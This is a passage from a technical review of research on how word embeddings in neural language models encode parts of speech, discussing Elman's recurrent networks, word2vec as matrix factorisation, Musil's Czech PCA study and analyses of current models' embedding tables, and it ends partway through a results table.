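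Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a problem with averaging. The internal vector depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering every occurrence separately. He reports that the tree had the same upper branches, and that every occurrence of a word fell under that word's own branch. This answers most of the objection, though running the same analysis on an untrained network would have tested it more directly.

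To test how much the preceding words contribute, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh set of sentences and ran them through the network with no further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Since training had never adjusted the connections from the input for "zog", its place must have come from the words before it. Elman compares this to the way people guess what an unfamiliar word means from its position in a sentence. The result also illustrates Plate's warning, since "zog" joined the human nouns though the network had learned nothing about "zog" itself.

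These sentences were too short to require much grammar. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman used sentences with relative clauses, in which verbs agreed with their subjects in number, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". As before, "boy" and "boys" were unrelated inputs. The network, which had 70 internal numbers, failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. After "boys who Mary chases", it correctly predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" rather than the nearer noun "Mary".

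This time Elman applied PCA to the internal vectors and followed their scores word by word through a few test sentences:

| Components | What varied along them |
|---|---|
| 2 | whether the main subject was singular or plural |
| 4 | nouns against verbs |
| 1 and 3 | subject nouns against object nouns, and the three kinds of verb |
| 1 and 11 | main clause against relative clause |

Number came before part of speech here, unlike in the French example, where the broader division came first. The embeddings were contextual, and the task often required keeping track of the subject's number across several words. Scores on component 2 differed between "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" starting at the first word, then converged at the main verb, by which point number no longer mattered for any prediction.

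That timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network used the information. Elman noticed that the network also kept successive relative clauses apart in sentences where doing so didn't affect any prediction. He also found the components by looking through the 70 available, and a pairing like 1 and 11 is easier to find after the fact than to predict. But the pattern on those two components recurred in all sentences of the same grammatical form, including ones that were not in the training text, which supports the interpretation.

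### The same clusters without a network

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's 1990 experiment and asked where the clusters came from. Their network had 29 inputs, one per word, and an internal vector of 150 numbers. Its predictions were less accurate than those of Elman's network, and when they averaged the internal vectors by current word, as he had, nouns and verbs separated poorly. The clusters improved a lot when they averaged the vectors by the word the network had to predict. Clustering words by the change each one caused in the internal vector worked about as well.

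They then repeated the cluster analysis without the network. For each word, they calculated the probability of every possible next word directly from the training sentences, and clustered the words by these lists of probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the one from their network's vectors averaged by current word. They got similar results for the other two ways of averaging, using the corresponding statistics of the sentences. Chater and Conkey concluded that the network was "successfully sampling the relevant statistic", and that the quality of the clusters depended more on the data than on the network. They predicted that a more powerful training method would produce much the same clusters.

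This is a strong argument against taking the 1990 tree as a sign that the network had worked out a grammar. The tree they matched came from their own network, which was worse than Elman's, so they didn't quite match his result. But the general point holds, as the French table illustrates with six words and no training.

The reply applies less easily to the 1991 network. After "boy who boys chase" the next verb has to be singular, and after "boys who boys chase" it has to be plural. The last three words are identical, so a table of which words follow each other can't distinguish the two cases. A network that gets both right must have kept information about the first word. The agreement is still a statistical regularity of the training sentences, but it spans a whole clause.

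Counting can also produce good embeddings for real languages. *Principal Word Vectors* (2020) builds them by counting how often each word appears in each context in a large text, rescaling the counts and applying PCA. These vectors did about as well as those of popular embedding methods on tests of word similarity and as input to a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. The context can be defined in different ways, for example as the words within a certain distance of the target word, or as the words grammatically related to it, such as the verb of which a noun is the subject.

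### Word2vec as the factorisation of a table

Word2vec never builds a table of counts, but its training amounts to compressing one. The relevant table compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In the French example, "table" has 12 of the 64 counts and "la" has 8, so if they were unrelated one would expect $12\times8/64=1.5$ counts for the pair. The actual number is 4, or 2.7 times as many. For "table" and "de" the ratio is only 1.3, because "de" is common before all nouns. The logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words:

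$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the single words.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec does best at its task when the product $v_i\cdot u_j$ equals the PMI of words $i$ and $j$, apart from adjustments for how training samples the pairs. Multiplying the word table by the neighbour table then gives the PMI table, so training *factorises* it. Two words with the same neighbours have the same row in the PMI table, so they get similar vectors.

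In practice the vectors are too short for an exact match. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers, which can only approximate such a table. Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which approximation word2vec finds, but it isn't the one with the smallest total squared error. That approximation mainly fits pairs of words that rarely or never occur together, because rare pairs have very large negative PMIs and pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", vectors made by minimizing squared error scored 8.4%, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

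Karkada and colleagues found an answer by slightly changing the problem. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a polynomial that is close to it when the vectors are small, and the PMI table with

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This also measures how far a pair departs from chance, but it always lies between −2 and 2. For "table" and "la" it is 0.91, for "table" and "de" 0.29, and for a pair that never occurs it is −2. They then proved that training minimises, up to constants,

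$$\lVert WW^\top-M\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is the word table and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is to find the eigenvectors of $M$, keep the $d$ with the largest eigenvalues, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is PCA with $M$ in place of the covariance matrix. The directions of greatest variation in the embeddings are then known from the word counts alone, before any training (strictly, this is for embeddings whose column means have not been subtracted).

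The result depends on several conditions:

- The polynomial replaces the true objective.
- Training weights word pairs so that frequent ones don't dominate.
- The vectors start out very small.
- Training proceeds in tiny steps on the statistics of the whole text.

The model also uses one table of vectors for both words and neighbours. Carrington, Bharath and Preston found that the usual objective, which uses two tables, allows many transformations of the vectors that leave its value unchanged. With one table, only rotations do this, and PCA undoes them.

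Under these conditions, the model learns the components one after another. Component $k$ emerges after a time of roughly $\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}$, where $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue and $s_k^2$ is its tiny initial variance, so components with large eigenvalues emerge first. For random starting vectors, this order has been derived but not yet fully proved. Ordinary word2vec comes close to meeting the conditions. Trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model scored 65.1% on the analogies, and its leading components matched those of word2vec.

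Those components had little to do with grammar. The words nearest to the first were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", those nearest to the second included "government" and "council", and the third was about places. Karkada and colleagues interpret them as biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. A likely reason is the context window, which took in 32 neighbours of each word, although they did not test whether it had this effect. In a window that wide, almost every French noun would have both "la" and "le" nearby, as would most verbs.

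If we apply the formula for $M$ to the French counts before running PCA, gender's share of the variance rises from 15% to 39%, because the frequent word "de" no longer outweighs the articles. The formula therefore doesn't inherently reduce the variance explained by grammatical categories. Whether a grammatical category explains the most variance depends on the window and the weighting as well as the language.

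A grammatical property can also be made up of components that look like topics. Karkada and colleagues subtracted the vectors of pairs such as "went" and "going". The differences shared a direction made up mostly of a few leading components, many of which related to history or change over time. Past-tense verbs are common in articles about the past, so some of what looks like tense in these vectors may be subject matter.

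### Predicting the next word

Language models that predict the next word depend more on word order, which seems to favour grammar. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared the internal vectors of such a model during training with those of models trained to label parts of speech or topics. The language model learned part of speech before topic, whereas in the word2vec experiments the topic components came first. During training, the language model's inner layers became more similar to those of the part-of-speech model while its embedding layer became less similar, so the embeddings may not learn grammar before topic even if the inner layers do.

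*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the factorisation account to this kind of training. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning a string of preceding words. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Zhao and Thrampoulidis subtract each column's mean and then decompose the table, which is equivalent to PCA on its rows. In their theory, long training gives the word embeddings approximately the same components in the same order. "Table" and "chaise" would be close because both can follow "il a acheté la" (he bought the), which "livre" can't follow.

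They tested this on a collection of simple children's stories, reduced to 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Single components were mostly impossible to interpret. But when they grouped words by whether their scores on the first several components were positive or negative, some groups consisted of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions or proper names. Contexts grouped the same way matched the words that follow them, so contexts like "want to" matched a group of infinitives and contexts like "was very" matched a group of adjectives. Five components give 32 such groups and seven give 128, so a few clear examples do not establish that most groups are grammatical. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, while those in real models have far fewer. It further assumes that training can set each context's vector freely, while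 real models compute it from the words in the context.

### Distribution and rules of grammar

In French, an adjective takes the feminine form whenever its noun is feminine. The table of French counts has a perfect gender component even though it doesn't contain this rule. A gender component in a model's embeddings is therefore good evidence that the model learned which words occur together, but it is not evidence that the model applies a rule of agreement, because the component would appear whether or not it does.

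Behaviour on new cases is more informative. Suppose a noun appears in a model's training data only after "la", never with an adjective or a pronoun. If the model then correctly predicts "ronde" instead of "rond" for that noun, it has applied information from article agreement to adjective agreement. Even this could happen through similarity alone, because the noun's vector would be close to that of "chaise" and the model would treat it like "chaise" without any general rule about feminine nouns.

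Whether that counts as a rule depends partly on the definition. Elman argued in 1991 that a rule, in the broadest sense, is anything that turns an input into an output, so networks have rules too, and the question is what kind. His own network shows how such rules might differ from those in a grammar book. It handled sentences it had never seen, as a system with rules should, but it began to lose track of which clause it was in after about three levels of nested clauses. A written rule for relative clauses has no such limit, although people do. Elman's example was "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow.

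## Nouns, verbs, adjectives and articles along the leading components

An invented table of counts can easily have a first component that separates nouns from verbs. Musil's study of Czech is the most direct test of whether real embeddings do too, because he ran both a classifier and PCA on embeddings from the same models. The classifier did about equally well on word2vec and all the translation models, but the PCA results were quite different across the embedding tables he examined.

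### Similar accuracy, different layouts

Musil trained three kinds of translation model on Czech and English fiction, each in both directions: a plain recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word; a recurrent network with attention, which can look back at individual words of the source sentence; and a transformer, the design behind today's language models. He took the Czech word tables from the *encoder* (the half that reads the source sentence) of the Czech–English models and the *decoder* (the half that writes the translation) of the English–Czech models. He also trained word2vec on the same Czech text, with vectors of the same length (512 numbers), so neither the text nor the length can explain differences between the tables.

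The labels came from a Czech dictionary with ten parts of speech. Musil kept only word forms that have a single part of speech in the dictionary, which left 21,882 out of about 25,000. The table shows his classifier's accuracy on held-out forms and where part of speech appeared in the PCA.

| Source of the Czech vectors | Accuracy | Part of speech along the components |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder | 94.7% (±0.9) | 1: verbs against nouns; 3: adjectives against nouns and verbs |
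| Recurrent decoder | 97.8% (±1.2) | 1: adjectives against nouns; 2: verbs against the rest; 7: adverbs |
| Attention encoder | 96.2% (±1.4) | not reported |
| Attention decoder | 96.1% (±1.3) | not reported |
| Transformer encoder | 96.4% (±1.5) | not reported |
| Transformer decoder | 93.4% (±3.9) | not reported |
| word2vec | 95.0% (±1.9) | 3 to 5: nouns against verbs |

The figures in brackets are twice the standard deviation over the ten test sets. Musil gives no majority baseline, but guessing "noun" every time would score this well only if more than 90% of the forms were nouns. That is very unlikely in Czech, where a single verb or adjective has many forms.

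The recurrent encoder and word2vec make the clearest comparison because their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. In the encoder's table, the first component separates verbs from other words. In word2vec's table, the four largest categories (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) lie on top of each other along the first two components and appear to form a single bell-shaped cloud. A plot of only those two components would not show what word2vec has learned about parts of speech.

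The decoder's table comes closest to what people usually expect. Nouns lie at one end of the first component and adjectives at the other, with verbs and adverbs in between. The second component separates the verbs from the rest, so a plot of the two components shows nouns, verbs and adjectives in three different places.

Musil's explanation is that a decoder has to produce grammatical Czech, while an encoder needs the part of speech only where it helps to settle the meaning. This fits the plain recurrent models, where the decoder has higher accuracy and mostly stronger correlations, but not the accuracies of the other two designs, where the decoder has no advantage. Among translation models, he reports the PCA layout only for the plain recurrent ones, so the contrast between encoder and decoder layouts rests on a single design. The three runs he shows with different random seeds are all of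 the recurrent encoder. They are good evidence that its verb–noun component is not an accident of random initialization, but they don't show whether a transformer has one.

An older study of word neighbours, Belkin and Goldsmith's *Using eigenvectors of the bigram graph to infer morpheme identity*, suggests one reason why a decoder might separate adjectives from nouns first. They linked each of the 1,000 most frequent words in an English corpus to the 20 words with the most similar neighbours, then drew a map from the eigenvectors of this network. This method is related to PCA but works on the links instead of on embeddings. They made one map from the words immediately before each word and another from the words immediately after. On the "before" map, "same" and "united" share a corner with nouns such as "world" and "system", because "the" precedes them all. On the "after" map, adjectives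 such as "social" and "national" have a corner almost to themselves.

A recurrent decoder uses the word it has just written to choose the next one, so the important property of a word is which words can follow it. Nouns and adjectives differ a lot in this property. This would explain the decoder's first component, but it is a guess that Musil did not test.

### Names, infinitives and modal verbs

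The components also revealed groups that were not among the ten labels. Along the second component of the recurrent encoder, the nouns split into two clusters. Musil sampled words from the smaller cluster and found almost only names, including "Bush", "Gordon" and "Hermiona" (the Czech Hermione). The decoder's third component has a similar cluster of names.

In word2vec, the verbs split into separate clusters. One consisted almost entirely of infinitives, such as "říct" (to say) and "odpovědět" (to answer). Another contained what Musil calls modal verbs, such as "mohl" (could) and "musí" (must). His sample from that cluster also includes "dokázala" (managed) and "podařilo" (succeeded), which are not modal verbs in the usual sense but also appear with infinitives. Word2vec seems to have grouped these words by the words that appear around them, and the label "modal verbs" fits the cluster only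 roughly.

The cluster of names was visible only in the histograms. A correlation with the label "noun" would not have revealed it, because names and common nouns share that label. A component that correlates with nouns may therefore depend mostly on one kind of noun rather than on nouns in general. In a collection of novels, names are a large and unusual kind.

### A table organised by something else

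Musil also trained a model to judge whether comments on a Czech film website were positive, neutral or negative, and repeated the analysis on its word embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word. The largest correlation between any component and any part of speech was 0.068, which he describes as more than ten times lower than in the other embeddings. The largest correlation in those embeddings must therefore have been above 0.68. Squaring these correlations gives the share of a component's variance that a part of speech accounts for, which is about 0.5% in the sentiment model and at least 46% in the others.

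The first component of the sentiment table ran from bad to good, with "stupidita" (stupidity) and "Kameňák", a Czech comedy rated 29% on the site, at one end and "geniální" (brilliant) and "Titanic" at the other. The second ran from mild words such as "průměrné" (average) to intense ones such as "naprosto" (absolutely). The points formed a triangle because very good and very bad words are also intense. The number "95" appeared among the words of praise because reviewers often give their rating as a percentage.

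The same kind of classifier that scored above 93% on the other tables "did not converge at all" on this one; its training never settled on a solution. This is weaker evidence that the table lacks part-of-speech information than a low score would be, because the scale of the numbers or the training settings can also prevent convergence. The vocabulary also differed from that of the other tables. Still, the near-zero correlations along every component make it very unlikely that part of speech accounts for much of the variation in this table.

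### Whether organisation is a stronger result than prediction

Musil's view that organisation is the stronger result is correct as a statement about geometry. If one component separates verbs cleanly from other words, a cut-off on that component is a linear classifier for verbs. But a linear classifier can exist even when no single component separates verbs cleanly, as word2vec shows.

The classifier did equally well on the recurrent encoder and word2vec, so a more organised table does not necessarily contain more information.

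The sentiment model supports Musil's further inference that an embedding table is organised by what matters most for the task, because sentiment came first and grammar hardly showed. Word2vec is harder to interpret. By the same reasoning, its first two components should capture something that matters more than part of speech, but Musil does not identify it. He also did not test the inference directly, which would involve removing the part-of-speech directions from the encoder and decoder tables and comparing how much each translation model gets worse.

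Another difficulty is that parts of speech differ in meaning as well as in grammar. Verbs mostly describe events and nouns mostly describe things or people, so a component that separates them could reflect either difference. Houghton and colleagues avoided this with words like "walk", exactly the kind of form that Musil discarded. They averaged the contextual embeddings of word $i$ in class $c$ and split each average, measured from the overall mean, into three parts:

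$$M_{i,c}=\alpha_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{i,c}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the same for "walk" as a noun and as a verb, $\beta_c$ is the same for all nouns or for all verbs, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is what remains, such as anything peculiar to "walk" as a noun. Only $\beta_c$ represents a general difference between nouns and verbs, and it accounted for just 1% to 3% of the variation. The vectors were contextual and English, so the figure does not apply to Czech embedding tables. But it gives reason to suspect that much of the distance between nouns and verbs in an ordinary embedding table comes from what the words typically mean.

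### Part-of-speech directions and principal components

Babazhanova and colleagues started with the directions that classifiers use rather than with the components. They counted closest matches and found that part of speech matches the leading components better than named entities do. For each component of the word2vec-type table, they used the cosine of the angle to find the closest match among 57 part-of-speech directions, 57 named-entity directions and 57 random ones, redrawing the random directions 100 times. For BERT, they used 133 directions of each kind.

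However, the comparison favoured part of speech. Each round of classifier training gave 40 directions for part of speech but only 19 for named entities. The 57 part-of-speech directions came from the first round and part of the second, while the 57 named-entity directions came from three full rounds, and the information available in later rounds was weaker. For BERT, the named-entity directions came from seven rounds. Taking 19 directions of each kind from the first round would have been fairer.

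The result is also hard to connect to nouns, verbs and adjectives. Forty directions per round suggest a fine-grained set of labels, probably with separate ones for singular and plural nouns or for different verb forms. A component could count as a match for part of speech if it was close to any one of these.

Babazhanova and colleagues conclude that part of speech influences the training objective more than named entities do. Like Musil, they infer importance from variance. An earlier study by several of the same researchers gives their conclusion some separate support. It removed each property from the vectors and found that removing part of speech had the greater impact. The PCA result agrees with that finding but would not be enough to establish it.

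### Groups found without PCA

Several other studies found grammatical groups by different methods, and people sometimes cite them as if they showed the same thing. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) examined the input table of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers. They grouped the rows by *k-means clustering*, which starts with a chosen number of centres (here 200), assigns each row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The groups ranged from 1 to 1,524 rows, and the researchers set aside 74 of them as mostly symbols, fragments or sets of a few specific words.

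Among the remaining groups, Grindrod and Grindrod found one with only adjectives, another with only verbs and two with only adverbs. They also list the two adverb groups among those whose words share an ending, here *-ly*, so it is hard to tell whether grammar or word form unites them. Other groups mix parts of speech. One has "smell", "smelled", "scent" and "aroma", and another has "laughed", "hilarious" and "amusing". The researchers tested statistically for properties such as concreteness, which affected 60 of the 200 groups, but judged parts of speech by eye.

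K-means shows which rows are close together, but not which directions separate the groups. Two groups of adjectives could be on opposite sides of the embedding space, and the list of groups would not show it. The result also depends on the number of groups chosen. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applied k-means to the output table of OLMoE, a more recent language model, and found that most groups were either syntactic or semantic. Its examples include a group of word stems from the run with 10 groups and a group about bees, with "bee", "bees" and "Honey", from the run with 5,000. So k-means on this table does not give a single answer about whether words group by form or by meaning.

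In *Word class representations spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Surendra, Schilling and colleagues (2023) examined a network's inner layers instead of a table of word embeddings. They trained a four-layer recurrent network on a German novel of about 40,000 words to predict the tenth word from the previous nine. Then they ran two unseen chapters through the network and coloured each internal vector by the part of speech of the word to be predicted. The colours were mixed at random in the first layer and formed clear clusters in the last.

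Surendra and colleagues drew their plots with *multidimensional scaling*, which arranges points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. In general, the method can't preserve all the distances, although they write that it does. For example, four points at equal distances from one another don't fit on a plane. The result doesn't depend on the plots, because they also computed a score from the full vectors. This score, the average distance within classes minus the average distance between classes, also showed clustering growing stronger from the first layer to the last.

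The word "spontaneously" in the title is more doubtful. The network took ready-made word vectors of 384 numbers as input and had to produce the same kind of vector for the next word. Such vectors usually contain part of speech already, as Musil's word2vec results show for Czech. The closer a layer is to the output, the more its vectors have to resemble those targets, so the clusters may come largely from the targets. The network did learn to predict something about the next word's class from the nine words before it, but it did not have to discover the classes from scratch.

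These vectors also group by the *next* word, as in Chater and Conkey's experiment, whereas a word table groups words by their own category. A cluster labelled "noun" in a plot of a language model's last layer may therefore consist of articles and adjectives, because the model predicts a noun after them.

Adjectives seem to be less distinct than nouns and verbs in some small models. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) plotted word vectors from small language models trained on the speech that a single child heard. Nouns and verbs formed two large clusters, while adjectives and adverbs mostly shared one. The plots used t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together. Surendra and colleagues avoided t-SNE because its plots depend heavily on the settings and can scramble the large-scale arrangement. The mixing of adjectives and adverbs is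 therefore more informative than the position of their cluster relative to the other two.

Of the studies described so far in this part of the report, only those by Musil and by Babazhanova and colleagues applied PCA to embeddings. The others are evidence that words of the same category are often close to each other. This would be expected if the categories also lay along leading components, but it is possible even if they do not.

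### The tables of current models

No published study appears to have repeated Musil's analysis on the input table of a current large language model. The closest, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), analyses the *output* tables of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. An output table has one row per word piece, and the model multiplies its final internal vector by each row to score the possible next pieces. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each use one table for both input and output, so their results also apply to the input table.

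Miyashita used singular value decomposition, which factors a table $W$ into $USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions, the diagonal of $S$ gives their strengths, and each column of $U$ ranks the whole vocabulary along one direction. If each column of $W$ has a mean of zero, the directions are the principal components. Miyashita did not subtract the means, so the first direction may mostly point from zero towards the average row, which reflects what the rows have in common rather than how they differ. In Qwen's table the first strength is 5.9 times the second, or 35 times when both are squared, and a large average would produce this kind of gap.

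The words with the highest scores on the leading directions were rarely a plain part of speech:

| Model | Direction | Words with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | punctuation, "and", "the", "a", "to", "for" |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | nouns for attributes and categories, such as "Colours" and "Ages" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 and 5 | English in spelling from before the nineteenth century, with the long s |
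| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | French plural adjectives, such as "sauvages" and "religieuses" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4, 8 and others | Korean characters |

A vocabulary of 150,000 to 250,000 tokens contains many languages, scripts and kinds of text, and these differences can easily account for more variance than the difference between nouns and verbs. A fair comparison with Musil would require restricting the embedding table to whole words of one language before running PCA.

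This analysis could also have missed a separation of nouns and verbs. Miyashita lists only the 20 pieces with the highest scores on each direction, which is about 0.01% of the vocabulary and covers only one end. If a direction had nouns at one end and verbs at the other, the list would contain 20 nouns or 20 verbs, depending on the arbitrary sign, and might look like just 20 words on some topic. Checking for a separation would require computing the correlations and histograms for all the words, as Musil did.

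In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted parts of speech in English texts from the input embeddings of Llama-3-8B with 88% accuracy, compared with 92% for vectors from layer 30. But their data consisted of word occurrences in running text, so common words appear in both training and testing, with the same input embedding each time. A classifier can therefore score well by learning the usual category of each common word. When they gave every word a random category in a control experiment on features from layer 30, a classifier still reached 54%. That is far below the accuracy for the real categories, but testing on word occurrences is less demanding than testing on held-out vocabulary, as Musil did.

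### Articles

There is much less evidence about articles than about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Musil's study used Czech, which has no articles. Repeating it in French would not help without a change of method, because he discarded every form with more than one part of speech. This filter would remove "le", "la" and "les", which can each be an article or a pronoun. For example, "la" is an article in "la table" and a pronoun in "je la vois" (I see it).

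Even if these forms were included, they would barely affect the leading components, because such a small category contributes very little variance. English has three articles and French has fewer than a dozen. For eight articles in a table of 25,000 words, the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the category's share of the words, is about 0.0003. Ordinary PCA gives an article the same weight as any other word, even though the article may occur thousands of times as often.

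Weighting each row by how often the word occurs changes this. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* uses this weighting when it runs PCA separately on each part of speech. If articles make up 8% of a text, their factor in a weighted PCA of the whole vocabulary would be $0.08\times0.92\approx0.074$, more than 200 times as large as before. But most of that weight would belong to one or two words, so a component that singles out "the" might reflect only what is special about "the", including its frequency, and not a category of articles.

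Classifiers have a similar problem with articles. Testing on held-out words would mean training on "a" and "an" and checking whether the classifier recognises a single word, "the", as an article.

What direct evidence there is places articles among other common function words:

- Grindrod and Grindrod found "The" in a RoBERTa group with "And", "It", "But" and "That". All five have a capital letter and no preceding space, so what they share may be that they begin sentences. Lower-case "the" and "a" are not among the example words for any group.
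- In GPT-OSS-120B, as Miyashita found, "the" and "a" appear at the top of the first direction together with punctuation, conjunctions and prepositions.
- On a French map that Belkin and Goldsmith made from neighbouring words, prepositions and conjunctions lie together in one region, well away from stripes of feminine, masculine and plural nouns. They do not say where the articles are.

Only one PCA result mentions articles. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) reports that Lakretz and colleagues used PCA in 2021 to show that the embeddings of nouns, adjectives, verbs and articles encode gender and number. If so, "la" would differ from "le" in roughly the way a feminine adjective differs from a masculine one. Articles could also form their own cluster, but this result doesn't show that they do.

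Sukumaran and colleagues found another sign that articles are tied to gender in French models. They added an invented noun to a small transformer and taught it the noun's gender from one to ten sentences, updating only the embedding table. The vector of "le" changed substantially even when none of the sentences contained "le", and even when the noun was feminine. The vector of "la", a slightly more frequent word, did not change in this way. They suggest that the model stores gender partly in articles and other words that go with a noun, as well as in the noun itself.

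A simpler explanation may be that the model often wrongly predicted "le". It used the same table for input and output, so each training step also adjusted the vectors of words that it wrongly predicted. Sukumaran and colleagues found that the model was biased towards the masculine, which could cause such errors, but they did not check for them.

The vectors of articles and nouns change differently as they pass through a model's layers. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tracked the nearest neighbours of each word's vector through the layers of four models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which process text from left to right, the neighbours of determiners (articles and words like "this"), pronouns and prepositions changed more than those of other words in the middle layers. In the other two models, which see the whole sentence at once, they changed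 least. The reason is unclear, but the researchers suggest that left-to-right models can connect an article to its noun only after processing the noun.

This explanation cannot be quite right for the article's own vector, because in a left-to-right model the vector for "the" receives no information from later words at any layer. More likely, the vector changes because it shifts from representing "the" to predicting what comes next, which would fit the results of Surendra and colleagues.

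Bondielli and colleagues made the most careful study of whether determiners form a category. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses each internal vector of Llama-3-8B as a combination of a few features out of about 131,000. Categories with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer features than nouns or verbs. The researchers point out that features for individual word forms would produce the same result, so it is not clear evidence of a compact category. Their test sentences support the word-form explanation. The activity for determiners took a single value where the determiner was always "the", and showed more structure only in sentences that alternated between "a" or "an" and no article.

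## What the leading components leave out

Even when nouns and verbs separate on a plot of the leading components, most of the differences among words within each class lie along later components. The difference between the classes sometimes lies there too, as in Musil's word2vec table.

### Components needed for a single part of speech

For *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, researchers at the University of Southern California trained word2vec on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They first replaced each word with its dictionary form plus a part-of-speech label, so "run" has one row of 300 numbers as a noun and another as a verb. They then ran a separate PCA on each class of words. For words that occur at least 100,000 times, with a context of one neighbour on each side, they needed this many components:

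| Class | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| nouns | 134 | 219 |
| proper nouns | 130 | 213 |
| adjectives | 124 | 212 |
| verbs | 112 | 205 |
| other words | 55 | 147 |

Even a PCA of verbs alone needs more than a hundred components to describe most of the differences between their embeddings.

The low figure for "other words" does not establish that articles or pronouns need few dimensions, because the class also includes numerals and symbols. Recent years appear very often in Wikipedia and in similar contexts, so the figure may be low partly because many of the words are numbers.

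The ranking of nouns above verbs also depends on word frequency. Among words that occur 1,000 to 10,000 times, nouns needed 182 components and verbs 179. Both totals are higher in this range partly because the samples were larger (813 words per class instead of 305), so only figures from the same frequency range are comparable.

The researchers also measured what is lost when a table keeps only its leading components. One test used 222 pairs of verbs that people had rated for similarity. The correlation between vector similarity and these ratings was 0.324 with all 300 numbers, 0.057 with the first 25 components of a PCA on the whole table, and 0.250 with the first 25 components of a PCA on verbs alone. On a larger set of 3,500 verb pairs, the PCA on the whole table reduced the correlation less, from 0.371 to 0.192. The leading components of a whole vocabulary can therefore omit much of what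 the table contains about verbs, even when 25 are kept instead of two.

### Whether parts of speech vary along the same directions

A PCA on verbs alone would have no advantage if verbs varied along the same directions as all other words. To compare two classes, the researchers took the top 100 components of each, $u_1,\dots,u_{100}$ and $v_1,\dots,v_{100}$, and computed the overlap of the two subspaces that these directions span:

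$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2.$$

For each component of the first class, the inner sum is the share of its squared length that lies inside the other subspace. The overlap is the average of these shares. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random direction in 300 dimensions has on average a third of its squared length inside any given 100-dimensional subspace, so two random 100-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 1/3.

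Two different classes had overlaps between 0.22 and 0.50. Two random halves of the same class, each with its own PCA, had overlaps between 0.55 and 0.65. The overlap between two classes should therefore be compared with about 0.6, not 1, because the top 100 components depend a good deal on which words are in the sample.

Every class overlapped more with itself than with any other class, by about 0.35 for proper nouns and 0.12 for nouns, but only 0.07 to 0.09 for verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which were closest to one another. So each class has some directions of its own, though verbs, adjectives and adverbs have few.

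Each PCA subtracts the mean of its own class, which removes the distance between classes and leaves only the variance within them. The leading components are therefore not the directions that separate nouns from verbs on a plot. If nouns and verbs formed two clouds of exactly the same shape, side by side, their overlap would be 1 even though a linear classifier could separate them perfectly. The overlap adds information that a plot of the two clouds doesn't give, but it doesn't show whether the clouds are separate.

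### What separate components cost

Using separate components for each class can lose relations between words of different classes. The researchers tested this with verbs and the nouns derived from them, such as "decide" and "decision". They kept 100 components per word and rebuilt each vector in the original 300 dimensions. They then ranked 129,677 nouns by their similarity to each of 5,646 verbs. A verb scores 1 if its highest-ranked derived noun comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

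The next table compares this score with the correlation between vector similarity and human ratings for pairs of nouns. "Weighted" means that each word counts in the PCA as often as it occurs in the text.

| Vectors | Noun similarity | Verb-to-noun score |
|---|---|---|
| all 300 numbers | 0.469 | 0.479 |
| one PCA, unweighted | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| one PCA, weighted | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| separate PCAs, unweighted | 0.412 | 0.395 |
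| separate PCAs, weighted | 0.431 | 0.245 |

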